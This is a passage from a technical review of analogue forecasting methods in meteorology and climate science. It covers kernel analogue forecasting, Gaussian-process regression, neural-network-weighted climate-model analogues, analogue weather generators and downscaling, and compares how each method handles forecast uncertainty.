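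Constructed analogues therefore overfit as regression does. In Tippett and DelSole's test on El Niño forecasts, adding predictors eventually gave erratic forecasts with little skill. With 20 predictors and 40 years of data, a plain regression would have an error variance about 1 + 20/(40 − 20 − 1) ≈ 2 times that of a forecast made with the true coefficients. Practical versions of the constructed analogue limit the weights, and Tippett and DelSole equated two of them with well-known remedies for overfitting, principal component regression, which keeps only the leading patterns, and ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. They attribute any remaining differences from regression to how forecasters prepare and truncate the data. This explains why the constructed analogue and linear regression, listed as separate methods in the Iowa soil-moisture test, had average errors within 5%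 of each other at every lead time.

Platzer and colleagues point out that the constructed analogue is the local regression used in analog data assimilation, but with every past state weighted equally. Giving nearby states more weight makes the method nonlinear.

### Why a plain kernel average is too smooth

With a fixed bandwidth, a kernel average has a bias that a longer library does not remove. Giannakis (2016), in *Kernel methods for nonparametric analog forecasting*, notes that the average converges to a smoothed version of the right answer, which can be much too flat. Shrinking the bandwidth as the library grows would remove the bias, but it leaves fewer analogues in each average.

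In an idealised climate cycle, the forecaster knows the current phase, and past phases cover the cycle evenly. The true forecast function is a sum of waves with one, two, three or more peaks per cycle. A Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 0.5 radians, about a twelfth of the cycle, shrinks the wave with m peaks by the factor λ_m = exp(−m²/8). It keeps 88% of the amplitude of the one-peak wave but only 32% of the three-peak wave. A 2 °C peak in the one-peak wave therefore becomes about 1.8 °C.

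Since the shrinkage factors are known, the forecaster can undo them. Kernel analogue forecasting does this for any library, with patterns computed from the data in place of the waves. Zhao and Giannakis (2014), in *Analog Forecasting with Dynamics-Adapted Kernels*, introduced it, and Alexander and Giannakis (2019), in *Operator-Theoretic Framework for Forecasting Nonlinear Time Series with Kernel Analog Techniques*, derived it as a least-squares problem. For a library of n past states x_i, each followed by an outcome y_i at the chosen lead time, it has five steps:

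1. Compute the kernel value k(x_i, x_j) for every pair of past states and put the values in an n × n matrix K.
2. Find the leading ℓ eigenvectors φ_j of K/n, with eigenvalues λ_j. Each assigns one number to every past state, and together they play the part of the waves.
3. Regress the outcomes on them: α_j = (1/n) Σ_i φ_j(x_i) y_i.
4. Extend each pattern to the present state x by a kernel sum divided by its eigenvalue: φ_j(x) = (1/nλ_j) Σ_i k(x, x_i) φ_j(x_i). The division reverses the smoothing.
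5. Forecast Σ_j α_j φ_j(x).

The forecast is still a weighted sum of past outcomes, but the weights can be negative, as in a constructed analogue. With the linear kernel k(x, x′) = xᵀx′, the method reduces to principal component regression, one of the versions that Tippett and DelSole identified. A linear kernel supplies at most as many patterns as x has components, all of them linear functions of x, whereas a Gaussian kernel can supply as many as there are distinct past states, including sharply curved ones.

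Alexander and Giannakis also treat kernel ridge regression, which keeps all the patterns but shrinks each by λ/(λ + η), where the forecaster chooses η. In the idealised cycle, with three waves kept in the first method and η = 0.1 in the second, the three estimators retain these shares of each wave:

| Peaks per cycle | Kernel average | Kernel analogue forecast | Kernel ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
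| 1 | 88% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 61% | 100% | 86% |
| 3 | 32% | 100% | 76% |
| 4 | 14% | 0% | 58% |

Every extra pattern also fits some of the noise in the outcomes. Alexander and Giannakis showed the trade-off on a simple rotation with 1,000 past states. At a lead of almost a quarter turn, the squared error in the forecast function was about 0.2 with one pattern and 0.0002 with 20, but rose to about 0.01 with more.

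### Kernels that follow the motion

Zhao and Giannakis also changed the measure of similarity. They compare delay vectors instead of single maps, and they use "cone kernels", which take account of the direction in which the system is moving. The later El Niño work uses the squared distance

d² = (‖Δx‖² / ‖ξ‖‖ξ′‖) · √((1 − ζcos²θ)(1 − ζcos²θ′)).

Here Δx is the difference between two states, ξ and ξ′ are their changes over the last time step, and θ and θ′ are the angles between Δx and those changes. The parameter ζ lies between 0 and 1. With ζ = 0.9, a state directly ahead on the same path is given a tenth of the squared distance given to a state equally far away to the side, which favours pairs in which one state is about to evolve into the other.

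Forecasts from kernel-weighted ensembles were significantly more skilful than forecasts from a single analogue in tests on a simple chaotic model of the atmosphere and on the North Pacific in a climate model.

### What a longer library guarantees

Alexander and Giannakis proved that the forecast function converges to the conditional expectation, first as the library grows without limit and then as the number of patterns increases. The conditional expectation has the smallest mean squared error of any function of the same predictors. The proof requires statistics that do not change over time, a record long enough to sample the typical states in the right proportions, and a kernel rich enough to represent any relation. Climate change violates the first condition. The theorem also gives no general rate of convergence, so a forecaster cannot use it to judge whether 100 years of data are enough.

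In tests on Lorenz-63, Alexander and Giannakis measured the lead time at which the error in the first two variables reached 60% of their natural standard deviation. It was 1.1 time units with 640 past states, 1.8 with 6,400, 2.1 with 64,000 and 2.7 with 512,000. An 800-fold increase in the library thus made the useful forecast about two and a half times as long.

The best possible forecast can still be poor if the predictors leave out too much. Suppose a point moves steadily counterclockwise round a circle of radius 1, and a forecaster predicts its vertical position from its horizontal position alone. When the horizontal position is 0, the point is at either the top or the bottom, so the conditional expectation of its current height is 0, a height it never has at that moment. A forecast for a quarter of a turn ahead is exact, because the vertical position will then equal the current horizontal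 one. In Lorenz-63, forecasts of the other two variables from the first alone had errors of at least 40% of the natural standard deviation, even at a lead time of zero. Adding 15 delays recovered most of the lost skill. Alexander and Giannakis warn that too many delays can make the forecast worse in a chaotic system, because distances averaged over a long window no longer separate states that will soon diverge.

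### Error bars from a second regression

The same machinery yields a conditional variance, which is itself the expectation of a squared error. The forecaster

1. uses the fitted function to forecast every past date in the library and squares each error;
2. repeats the regression with these squared errors in place of the outcomes;
3. evaluates the result at the present state and takes the square root.

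The second regression can return a negative variance, so Alexander and Giannakis use its absolute value. Giannakis's earlier version took a kernel-weighted average of the squared errors, which cannot be negative. *Analog-Based Forecasting of Turbulent Velocity* (2024) also gives a variance for each forecast, using a weighted linear regression on the analogues' delay vectors.

In Lorenz-63 the error bars mostly contained the true trajectory, except at some extremes, and their average size agreed well with the actual errors. They could still have been too large or too small for particular kinds of state.

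A variance also doesn't describe the full distribution. For the point at horizontal position 0, the method would correctly give a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but a normal curve with those values peaks at a height that never occurs. The method can instead estimate the probability of an event if each outcome is replaced by 1 when the event happened and 0 when it didn't. These estimates can fall below 0 or above 1, so Alexander and Giannakis cut them off at those limits, whereas the S-shaped curve used for rainfall stays within them. *Bridging data science and dynamical systems theory* (2020) also describes diffusion forecasting, a related kernel method that approximates expected values under the system's dynamics.

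The second regression leaves out the uncertainty about the fitted function. Suppose the forecaster fits 150 patterns to 1,500 months with independent errors of variance σ². The function fits some of the noise, so its squared errors on those months average only 0.9σ². On new months they average 1.1σ², because the function is slightly wrong. The error bars are then about 10% too narrow. In the Lorenz-63 test, with 3,000 patterns and 64,000 states, the same calculation gives about 5%, although successive states are far from independent.

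The problem is worst for a state unlike anything in the library. With a plain Gaussian kernel, all the kernel values are close to zero for such a state, and so are the forecast anomaly and its error bar. The small error bar would wrongly suggest high confidence, even though the library contains little information relevant to the forecast.

### Forecasting El Niño

In *Extended-range statistical ENSO prediction through operator-theoretic techniques for nonlinear dynamics*, Wang, Slawinska and Giannakis (2020) forecast the Niño 3.4 index, the average sea temperature anomaly in a central strip of the tropical Pacific. Their predictors were 12-month histories of monthly temperature maps of the Indian and Pacific Oceans. They trained the method on observations from 1870 to 1997 and tested it on 1998 to 2017. The baseline was a linear inverse model, which describes the ocean by its leading EOFs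 and assumes that these evolve linearly. They repeated the comparison in climate model simulations, with 1,100 simulated years for training and 200 for testing. The table gives the lead time, in months, at which the correlation between forecast and outcome fell to 0.6 and to 0.5.

| Test period | Kernel analogues, 0.6 | Kernel analogues, 0.5 | Linear model, 0.6 | Linear model, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
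| Observations, 1998–2017 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Observations, 1998–2007 only | 12 | at least 14 | 5 | 6 |
| Simulation, 200 years | 17 | 24 | 11 | 18 |

Over the full 20 years, the kernel method gained about three months of lead time over the linear model, mostly from the first decade. In the second decade, its correlation fell to 0.5 at nine months, compared with six or seven for the linear model. The size of the gain is uncertain because 20 years include only a few El Niño events. The 200-year simulation is stronger evidence that the kernel method beats a linear model, by six months at both thresholds. It is weaker evidence that a long library helps, because the linear model also improved greatly in the simulation, which suggests that the simulated El Niño is easier to predict than the real one.

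Forecasts of El Niño usually lose skill when they extend through the northern spring. In the observations, the linear model's correlation dropped to between 0 and 0.3 for June to September, while the kernel method's stayed at about 0.4 or higher. A kernel forecast started in June 2015 predicted a peak of about 2.1 °C that December, compared with an actual 2.5 °C, and one started in May predicted 1.5 °C. Wang and colleagues judge the overall skill comparable to that of a group of North American climate models, although the test periods differed. They also cite a neural network that gave useful forecasts out to 17 months but needed thousands of simulated years for training.

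Wang and colleagues then forecast the probability of El Niño and La Niña without an ensemble, by regressing a variable that is one when the event occurs and zero otherwise. In the simulation, these probabilities had smaller squared errors than the linear model's at every lead time. The kernel method's probabilities became less sharp as they became less accurate, while the linear model's stayed about as sharp at long leads as at short ones even though their errors grew, which is a sign of overconfidence. For the real ocean, Wang and colleagues considered the test period too short to compute all their probability scores reliably.

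Errors in the library also affect kernel forecasts. In an experiment in Giannakis's lectures, a climate model's output served as the library for forecasting the observed Pacific decadal oscillation, a slow pattern of North Pacific temperatures. Ensemble analogue forecasts had only slightly lower errors than persistence, which assumes that the present anomaly will last, but they correlated better with the outcome. Autoregressive models, which predict the oscillation's index linearly from its past values, fitted the training data well but did not beat persistence.

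### A prior on the forecast function

Gaussian-process regression is the Bayesian counterpart. Its prior treats the whole forecast function f as a Gaussian process, like the rain surfaces in the Pennsylvania model but defined over states instead of places, with mean zero and a covariance given by the kernel k(x, x′). Similar states should therefore have similar outcomes, and the bandwidth sets how quickly that expectation fades. Each observed outcome is f(x_i) plus independent normal noise of variance σ². Given the library, f(x) at the present state has

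posterior mean = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

posterior variance = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x),

where k(x) lists the kernel values between the present state and each past one.

The posterior mean equals the kernel ridge regression forecast with the same kernel and σ² = nη. It differs from the kernel analogue forecast, which discards some patterns instead of shrinking them, but both approach the conditional expectation as the library grows, given a suitable kernel and settings. With a linear kernel, the posterior mean is the ridge version of the constructed analogue, so that method also has a Bayesian interpretation.

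An example with a single past state shows what the prior adds. The prior variance is 4, the noise variance is 1, and the past outcome is an anomaly of 3. The similarity is the kernel value divided by the prior variance.

| Similarity to the past state | Posterior mean | Standard deviation of f | Standard deviation of the forecast | Weighted mean of analogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3 |
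| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Almost 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3 |

The weighted mean is 3 in every row because the only analogue always receives all the weight. As the match worsens, the Gaussian process prediction moves back towards climatology and its error bar widens, reflecting uncertainty that the second regression does not capture.

The Gaussian process has the opposite weakness, because its posterior variance depends on where the past states lie but, for given settings, not on the outcomes. The error bar would be the same whether ten close analogues all led to the same temperature or to ten very different ones. The standard version also assumes that the noise is equally large in every state, whereas weather is more predictable in some states than in others. To capture both kinds of uncertainty, a forecaster could let σ² vary with the state, though this makes the computation harder.

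Munch, Poynor and Arriaza (2017) brought the approach to ecological forecasting, with delay vectors of past abundances as the states. They gave each delay its own bandwidth, so fitting the model to data can effectively remove delays that do not help. Their model puts priors on the bandwidths, as the Iowa model does, but unlike that model it has a proper likelihood, because the Gaussian process specifies one joint distribution for all the outcomes.

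That advantage weakens at long lead times. Six-month forecasts issued in successive months share five months of weather, so their errors are correlated. If a model assumes the errors are independent, it counts much of the same evidence several times, and its posterior is too narrow.

Hamzi, Maulik and Owhadi (2021) used kernel regression with a kernel learned from the data to forecast weekly global sea temperatures and daily temperatures over North America. The North American forecasts were clearly better than climatology and persistence.

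Computing time and memory limit the size of the library. A standard Gaussian process with a library of n states requires solving a system of n equations, and the work grows with the cube of n. This is manageable for the 1,536 months in Wang and colleagues' training record, but for the 64,000 states of the Lorenz-63 test, the matrix K alone would take up about 33 gigabytes.

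## Climate-model analogues chosen by neural networks

Analogue forecasts of the coming seasons and years usually have too few past observations to search. Rader (2024) points out in *Bridging Human and Artificial Intelligence* that the satellite era offers fewer than 100 independent observations at these timescales. Climate models provide many more states to search, because modelling centres have run hundreds of simulations of the past and future climate, each with its own sequence of El Niños and cold winters. A forecaster can look in these simulations for a state like today's, called a model analogue, and see what happened next.

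Forecasting with model analogues takes little computation because the simulations already exist. It also avoids the drift seen in initialised prediction systems, which start a climate model from the observed ocean and atmosphere. The model's climate differs from the real one, so those forecasts drift towards the model's climate. A model analogue is already a state of that climate, so its forecast avoids this drift. But the forecast inherits the model's errors, like the error δ that analogue filters cannot detect.

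By Van den Dool's reasoning, even 10,000 simulated years are too few to provide close matches for the whole globe, so the forecaster also needs to limit the match to part of the global state.

### A map of where two states must agree

Matching climate states over the whole globe gives weight to places that don't affect the forecast, while matching only the target region leaves out distant oceans that may influence it. As a compromise, Rader and Barnes (2023), in *Optimizing Seasonal-To-Decadal Analog Forecasts With a Learned Spatially-Weighted Mask*, trained a neural network to learn a weight for each grid point. The resulting map shows where two states must agree to evolve similarly.

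Let x_g and x′_g be the anomalies of two states at grid point g, w_g the weight there, and G the number of grid points. The method multiplies both states by the weights and takes the mean squared difference:

D = (1/G) Σ_g w_g² (x_g − x′_g)².

Suppose there are only two places, with weights of 1.8 and 0.2, and today's anomaly is 1 in both. One simulated state has anomalies of 1 and −1, and another has 0 and 1. Without weights, their distances from today's state are 2 and 0.5, so the second state is closer. With weights, the distances are 0.08 and 1.62, so the first is much closer, because it matches today's anomaly at the place with the larger weight.

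The network does not search for analogues during training. It takes pairs of simulated states, computes D for each pair, and predicts from D how much the two outcomes will differ in the target region. In the simplest version, training adjusts the weights and two constants, a and b, to reduce the average of

[a·D + b − (mean squared difference between the two outcomes)]².

Afterwards the forecaster needs only the map, and ranks the whole library by D.

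In the idealised case where the outcome is a linear function of independent grid-point anomalies, with coefficients β_g, plus noise, the squared difference between two outcomes is on average Σ β_g² (x_g − x′_g)² plus a constant. This has the same form as a·D + b, so the best weights are proportional to the absolute values of the β_g. The map therefore shows how strongly each grid point influences the outcome, but not whether the influence is positive or negative. If warmth in either of two places raises the outcome equally, a state with warmth in one place and a state with the same warmth in the other lead to the same outcome, but D between them is large.

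A network that predicts the outcome directly can use the signs. Rader reports that such a network was more skilful than the weighted analogues in both of the original tests. The analogues, however, give an ensemble of complete simulated futures and a map that the forecaster can inspect.

Those tests used 100 simulations of 1850 to 2005 from one German climate model. Subtracting the average of many simulations removes the warming they share and leaves the natural variations. The library consisted of 35 simulations, or 5,460 years. In forecasts of North Atlantic temperature for the next five years, the network gave most weight to the Greenland Sea and the Gulf Stream region. Forecasts from the ten best analogues were more accurate than those from analogues matched on the whole globe or the target region, though they did poorly on the most extreme anomalies. When started from observations, the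 forecasts were about as accurate as those of an initialised system, but that comparison covers only ten start dates.

For forecasts of El Niño a year ahead, most weights were close to 1, and the gain over global matching was small. Setting the smallest 95% of the weights to zero left the skill about the same. Of the four regions that remained, removing the tropical Atlantic reduced skill the most, although forecasts made by matching on that region alone were no better than climatology. The weights show what helps to pick analogues in this model, but they don't establish a physical cause.

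### Forecasts weeks to months ahead

*AI-Informed Model Analogs for Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Prediction* (Landsberg, Barnes and Newman, 2025) applied the method to forecasts two weeks to two months ahead. At this range, the atmosphere's starting state has lost much of its influence, and the slowly changing ocean is only weakly predictive. Toride and colleagues had earlier used the method to forecast El Niño skilfully at longer range, but their forecasts had no skill at this one.

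The simulations came from the American model CESM2. For the monthly forecasts, 19 simulations of 1850 to 2100 formed the library, ten supplied the training states, two served to decide when to stop training, and two were for testing. The daily forecasts used a library of five simulations of 1850 to 1949. Landsberg and colleagues chose three quite different targets:

| Target | Form of the forecast | Variables matched | Analogues |
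|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California summer temperature, weeks 3–4 | Cold, middle or warm third | Surface temperature | 1,500 |
| Midwestern summer temperature, month 1 | A value | Surface temperature | 50 |
| North Atlantic winter winds at 250 hPa, months 1–2 | Weak, middle or strong third at each grid point | Surface temperature and 250 hPa wind | 400 |

The k nearest states form an equally weighted ensemble. For the Midwest, the ensemble's average is the single-valued forecast and its distribution is the probabilistic forecast. For the other two targets, the probability of each tercile is the share of analogues that fall in it, and the tercile with the most analogues is the single forecast.

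The Midwestern ensemble is small because an average over too many analogues approaches climatology. The other ensembles can be large because their forecasts use the most common third, which can still be informative when it contains only slightly more analogues than the other two. The 1,500 analogues for California come from only 500 simulated summers, an average of three days from each, so the forecast differs only slightly from climatology.

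The baselines were climatology, persistence, and ordinary analogues matched over either the whole globe or the target region. Landsberg and colleagues scored the Midwestern distribution with the CRPS and the other two targets with a Brier score summed over the three classes. The learned map beat all the baselines on both unseen simulations and ERA5, a reanalysis of real weather since 1940.

For the Atlantic winds, it raised the Brier skill score by 19% on simulations and 13% on the reanalysis. For California, the gains were 4% and 71%. The skill scores themselves are very small, so a tiny change in the forecast probabilities can produce a large percentage gain. For example, if a perfectly reliable forecast gives the three thirds probabilities of 42%, 33% and 25%, its expected Brier score is 1 − (0.42² + 0.33² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.652, against 0.667 for climatology, which is a skill score of only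 0.02.

Agreement among the analogues helps to identify the better forecasts. Climatology misclassifies about 67% of cases. In California, the learned map cut this error rate on the reanalysis by just over 4%, to about 64%. For the quarter of forecasts with the most agreement, it cut the rate by over 9%, to about 61%. With global matching, however, discarding the forecasts with the least agreement made the rest worse at first.

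The reanalysis test is somewhat easier than real-time forecasting. Landsberg and colleagues removed the warming with a cubic curve fitted to the whole record and defined the thirds from the test period, and a real-time forecaster could do neither. The best number of analogues also differed between simulations and reanalysis in California, and the main results use the number that scored best on each dataset.

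In a limited comparison with three operational models for the Midwest, the analogues had a skill score of 0.068 for mean absolute error one month ahead. The American model scored 0.14 at half a month and 0.085 at a month and a half, while the two Canadian models scored close to zero or below. For the most extreme 15% of forecasts, the analogues scored 0.24, in the middle of the models' range. The comparison used different evaluation periods. It also covers only single-valued forecasts, so it gives no evidence about the probabilities.

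Landsberg and colleagues also tested the Atlantic map by setting parts of it to zero. Removing either temperature or wind reduced skill significantly, and removing temperature reduced it more. The map gave high weight to the El Niño region, the Philippine Sea and the jet stream over the eastern Pacific, all of which have known links to Atlantic weather. They ran these tests only on simulations because the effects were too small to detect in the reanalysis.

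### Uncertainty about the map

The probabilities in these forecasts come entirely from the spread of the analogues' outcomes. Training produces one map of weights, and the forecasts don't account for uncertainty in it. None of these studies puts a prior on the weights or computes a posterior for them, whereas the Iowa soil-moisture model averaged over its matching choices.

Rader trained nine networks from different random starting points, and they produced almost the same map for the North Atlantic and slightly different ones for El Niño. A forecaster could pool the analogues from all nine, but this would still understate the uncertainty, because the networks all learned from the same simulations of one climate model, and a different model might give a different map.

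*A Self-Supervised Analogue Framework for Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting of Heat Extremes* (Mortier, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching for analogues in a compressed description of the global atmosphere, ocean and land instead of on the map. The idea resembles the learned similarity used for station forecasts of wind and sunshine, but is applied to heat extremes weeks ahead.

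### One to ten years ahead

*Multi-Year-to-Decadal Temperature Prediction using a Machine Learning Model-Analog Framework* (Fernandez and Barnes, 2025) uses a library of more than 100,000 simulated years from 29 climate models, because a single model is a narrow basis for a forecast. It forecasts annual temperature up to ten years ahead in five regions, including the western United States and southern India.

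The simulation data keep the warming trend. Many of the simulations run to 2100 under rising emissions, so the library contains climates warmer than any on record, unlike the fifteen observed springs used for the Pennsylvania rainfall projections. The search also ignores the calendar year. If a model warms too quickly and reaches today's temperatures in its simulated 2005, that year can serve as the analogue for today, although the model's later warming will probably still be too fast.

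They also compare the two years before the present one, with less weight on the earlier years, which works like an embedding. The table gives skill scores relative to the climatology of the previous 30 years, averaged over all regions and lead times for 1931 to 2023.

| Ensemble | Skill of the distribution (CRPS) | Skill of the mean (squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 analogues, learned map | 0.128 | 0.256 |
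| 30 analogues, whole globe | 0.107 | 0.251 |
| 30 analogues, target region | 0.087 | 0.152 |
| All simulations of the forecast year | −0.221 | 0.337 |

Averaging all the simulations gave the best single-valued forecast, so the analogues did not improve on the models' shared warming trend. They did improve the spread, which was far too wide in the full set. Rescaling the full set's spread to fit past errors would be simpler, and it would be a harder baseline to beat than the unadjusted set. The learned map performed slightly better than global matching.

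Climatology is a weak baseline here. In a region that warms by 0.2 °C per decade, the 1981–2010 average is about 0.5 °C too cold for 2020. Any method that follows the trend will beat that average, by a wider margin at longer leads, which is why the skill scores rose with lead time.

In a more demanding test, Fernandez and Barnes compared 70 analogues with 70 bias-corrected forecasts from four initialised models for 1994 to 2018 and found broadly similar skill. The analogues did better in the western United States and the Amazon beyond the first year, and the initialised models did better around the African Great Lakes. In the latest version of the paper, retraining the map on observations made a negligible difference, although Landsberg and colleagues cite the paper as showing that such retraining helps.

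### Where initialised systems still win

Model analogues can be chosen without a neural network. In *Seamless seasonal to multi-annual predictions of temperature and Standardized Precipitation Index*, Acosta Navarro, Aranyossy and colleagues (2025) compared one month of observed global sea temperatures with 149 simulations from 19 models, using no learned weights. They took the best-matching year from each simulation for temperature and the best five for the precipitation index, which expresses rainfall relative to what is normal for the place and season. Because an analogue can come from any year between 1960 and 2030, they replaced its warming trend with the one for the forecast year.

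Temperature forecasts for the next three months were generally less skilful than those of the European centre's seasonal system, SEAS51, most clearly over oceans such as the North Atlantic. The difference over land was mostly not statistically significant. The two systems had comparable skill in forecasting rainfall between autumn and spring. The analogues followed El Niño well but greatly underestimated year-to-year swings in the tropical Atlantic and the eastern Indian Ocean, perhaps because averaging so many analogues, some of them poor matches, smooths the forecast too much.

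For one and two years ahead, the analogues were about as good as EC-Earth3, an initialised system that starts its forecasts each November. For four years ahead, the November analogues were worse than EC-Earth3. In the northern subtropics they were also worse than the plain average of the simulations, probably because of biases.

Their main advantage is that a forecaster can make a new forecast every month. For global temperature from July to the following June, analogues chosen in June had a correlation of 0.74 with the observations after the warming signal was removed, compared with 0.26 for the EC-Earth3 forecast from the previous November. This comparison measures the value of seven months of newer data and gives little evidence about which method makes better use of the same data.

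Acosta Navarro and colleagues compared an ensemble of 149 analogues with initialised systems of 25 members each, and they acknowledge that part of the analogues' skill comes from the larger ensemble. They scored only the ensemble average, so their study does not test the ensemble's probabilities.

### Weather generators that jump between analogues

A library can also supply more sequences of weather than it contains. An analogue weather generator typically builds each one as follows:

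1. Find the past days most like today and pick one at random.
2. Move to the day that followed it and record that day's weather.
3. Find the analogues of this new day, pick one at random, and continue until the sequence is long enough.

Repeating the process gives an ensemble. A sequence may combine a wet day from 1990 with a wet day from 2003, so its total over several days can exceed any on record, even though each day's rainfall was observed. The ensemble is less varied at the start. For example, if the generator chooses among 20 analogues, 100 sequences contain at most 20 different outcomes for the first day.

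Krouma and Messori (2026) used two analogue-based generators, one for rainfall and one for wind, in *Ensemble forecasts of isolated and compound wind and precipitation extremes in Europe*. Krouma explains in a European Geosciences Union post, *Can Weather Analogues forecast Europe's Wind and Rainfall Extremes?*, that the rainfall generator takes its analogues from the European centre's reforecasts. The wind generator matches 500 hPa height and sea-level pressure. Each generator produced 100 sequences for nine European locations, up to ten days ahead.

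Both generators improved on the European centre's own forecasts, whose ensemble was often too narrow. Raw ensembles commonly have this problem at a single place, so an ensemble calibrated against past observations would have been a stronger baseline. The generators often correctly predicted that an extreme would occur but overestimated some of the most intense ones. Their skill for the rarest winds varied from place to place, and the reforecast archive is too short to hold many analogues of the rarest weather patterns.

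Krouma and Messori then combined the two forecasts to predict heavy rain and strong wind together, or within five days of each other. The combined forecasts reproduced the main geographical patterns, such as wind followed by rain at Brest and Bergen, but contained too many of these sequences at some stations. This error could be partly because the generators choose their analogues separately, so the rain and wind in a combined forecast may come from different storms.

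### Analogues as the starting point of a generative model

Most generative weather models start from random noise and transform it into a realistic field. *Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport for Spatially Coherent Probabilistic Downscaling*, by Ophélia Miralles of the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, describes a downscaling method that starts instead from the past errors of a neural network. This first network estimates the weather over the Nordic region on a 2.5-km grid from the global state. The method finds the 64 most similar dates in an archive, using 32 numbers that summarise eight weather variables, and takes the network's errors on 20 of them.

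A second network then adapts each past error field to the present weather. During training, the method takes an analogue's error field F₀ and the true one F₁ for the target date, and mixes them in a random proportion t:

F_t = (1 − t)F₀ + tF₁.

The network is trained on mixtures of an analogue's error, F₀, and the true error, F₁. Its inputs are the mixture F_t, the fraction t of the way from F₀ to F₁, and the current weather, and it learns to predict the change F₁ − F₀. For example, if the analogue's error at some point is 2 and the true error is 5, the halfway mixture is 3.5 and the correct prediction is 3. To make a new ensemble member, the method starts at an analogue and follows the predicted change in 20 small steps. A final network converts the compressed result into 81 weather fields.

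Miralles tested the value of the analogues on 32 dates by training the same network from other starting points. The analogues gave a lower CRPS than plain random noise or randomly chosen past cases, and adapting them worked better than using them unchanged. But noise with realistic spatial correlations gave better probabilities at each point than the analogues did, with a lower CRPS and a smaller error in the mean. The analogues better reproduced the amount of variation at each spatial scale.

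On 96 dates in 2025, the ensemble's CRPS was lower than the first network's absolute error for all 81 fields. That is a fairly easy test, because if a forecast's errors are normal, replacing the single value with a distribution of the right width gives a CRPS 29% lower than the absolute error. For six-hourly rain, the ensemble's CRPS was about 54% lower. The rain ensemble had too much spread overall, yet its 90% intervals contained only about 85% of the observed amounts. The most humid values between 400 and 700 hPa were 40% to 60% too high.

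The input in these tests was an analysis of the global weather at the same moment, so the ensemble covers only uncertainty about local detail. A forecast several days ahead would also need to include uncertainty about the large-scale weather. The whole system took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, and generating a 20-member ensemble takes about four minutes.

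## How the methods differ in their uncertainty, and the limits they share

All seven methods can attach a probability to a forecast. Depending on the method, the probability reflects variation in the weather that followed similar past states, uncertainty about the method's settings, or both.

| Method | What it matches | What it treats as unknown | Where the spread comes from | Calibration test |
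|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reforecast analogues for rain | Today's rain forecast over a region with the same model's past forecasts | Nothing | Observed rain on the matching dates | Yes. Probabilities were too low at short range |
| Analog ensemble for wind and temperature | Several forecast variables at one place, over three successive times | Nothing | Observations on the matching dates | Yes. Rank histograms were nearly flat, but small spreads were too small and large ones too large |
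| Iowa soil moisture model | Paths of Pacific temperature over several months | Number of neighbours, embedding length, bandwidth, error variance | One normal error, plus disagreement between parameter values | No. The intervals appear only in graphs |
| Pennsylvania rainfall model | Four days of pressure and temperature patterns | Each day's rain level, the bandwidth, the variances, the storm types | Variation around the analogues' average level, then a random rain surface | Partly. A tail-weighted CRPS for pooled daily maxima, with no count of interval coverage |
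| Analog data assimilation | The estimated current state, or part of it | The state, but not the analogue settings | The previous estimate's uncertainty, plus the analogues' scatter | No. The scores cover only the mean |
| Kernel analogue forecasting | Histories of maps, through a kernel | Nothing has a prior | A second regression, on past squared errors | Partly. Error bars matched the errors on average in a toy system |
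| Model analogues with a learned map | Simulated climate states, weighted by place | Nothing. The map is a single estimate | Outcomes of the closest simulated states | Partly. CRPS and Brier scores, with no reliability diagram in the main text |

The two methods with priors on their matching settings have the least evidence that their intervals are right, partly because they were tested on less data. The analog ensemble was tested against observations from 550 stations on 100 days, while the Iowa model was tested against May data from seven years.

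A good CRPS does not establish that an ensemble is calibrated either, because the score depends on both calibration and sharpness. An ensemble can improve its CRPS while events it gives a 30% chance still happen 20% of the time. In another version of the subseasonal study described above, Landsberg, Newman and Barnes (2025) report that the learned map raised CRPS skill for Midwestern summer temperature by 5% on simulations and 48% on the reanalysis, but those gains alone do not show that the forecasts were calibrated.

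### The same average, a different spread

Suppose five analogues led to outcomes of 2, 3, 4, 9 and 12, and on another occasion five led to 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7. Both sets average 6, but their standard deviations are about 4.3 and 0.7. The analog ensemble uses the outcomes themselves as members, so it gives a 40% chance of an outcome above 8 in the first case and a 0% chance in the second.

The Iowa model has one error variance for all years. If the two kinds of year were equally common, the fitted variance would be near the average, (18.5 + 0.5)/2 = 9.5, or a standard deviation of 3.1. In both cases, with equal weights and fixed parameters, the model would forecast a 95% interval of 6 ± 6 and a 26% chance of more than 8.

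This fault is hard to detect with a simple check. If the outcomes followed normal distributions with standard deviations of 4.3 and 0.7, the common interval would cover 84% of outcomes in scattered years and practically all of them in quiet years. Over all years it would cover 92%, close enough to 95% to pass most tests. The squared error of the mean would be the same either way. The fault would show in the CRPS, which would average 1.63 with the common variance and 1.41 with the correct variance for each year.

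Averaging over parameters makes some of McDermott and Wikle's intervals wider than others, but it captures little of the difference between the analogues' spreads. Suppose the outcomes, ordered from the nearest analogue to the farthest, are 2, 12, 3, 9 and 4 in the scattered case and 5, 7, 6, 6 and 6 in the quiet case. If the posterior gave equal probability to every number of neighbours from one to five, the forecasts in the scattered case would be 2, 7, 5.7, 6.5 and 6. Adding their variance to the error variance of 9.5 gives a standard deviation of 3.6, compared with 3.1 in the quiet case. The analogues' spreads differ sixfold, but the forecast standard deviations differ by only 15%. Because the error term is symmetric, the skewed intervals that McDermott and Wikle report must also come from this averaging.

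The analog ensemble's widths include the sampling noise described earlier, so they are not simply better. Two samples of five from the same normal distribution have standard deviations that differ by a factor of two or more about 21% of the time. A compromise is to give each year its own variance but pull it towards the common one. If the common variance of 9.5 gets the same weight as the five outcomes, the standard deviations become 3.7 and 2.2.

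The scatter can also come from analogues that match the present state poorly. If the five analogues behind 2, 3, 4, 9 and 12 differed from the present state by −4, −3, −2, 3 and 6 units, a straight line would fit the outcomes exactly. The local regression used in analog data assimilation would then forecast 6 with no spread, while the analog ensemble would still give a spread of 4.3. The width of the Pennsylvania model's forecast does not depend on the scatter of the analogues' levels. It changes with the weather mainly because the pressure and temperature patterns alter the odds of each storm type.

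### Weights that look like probabilities

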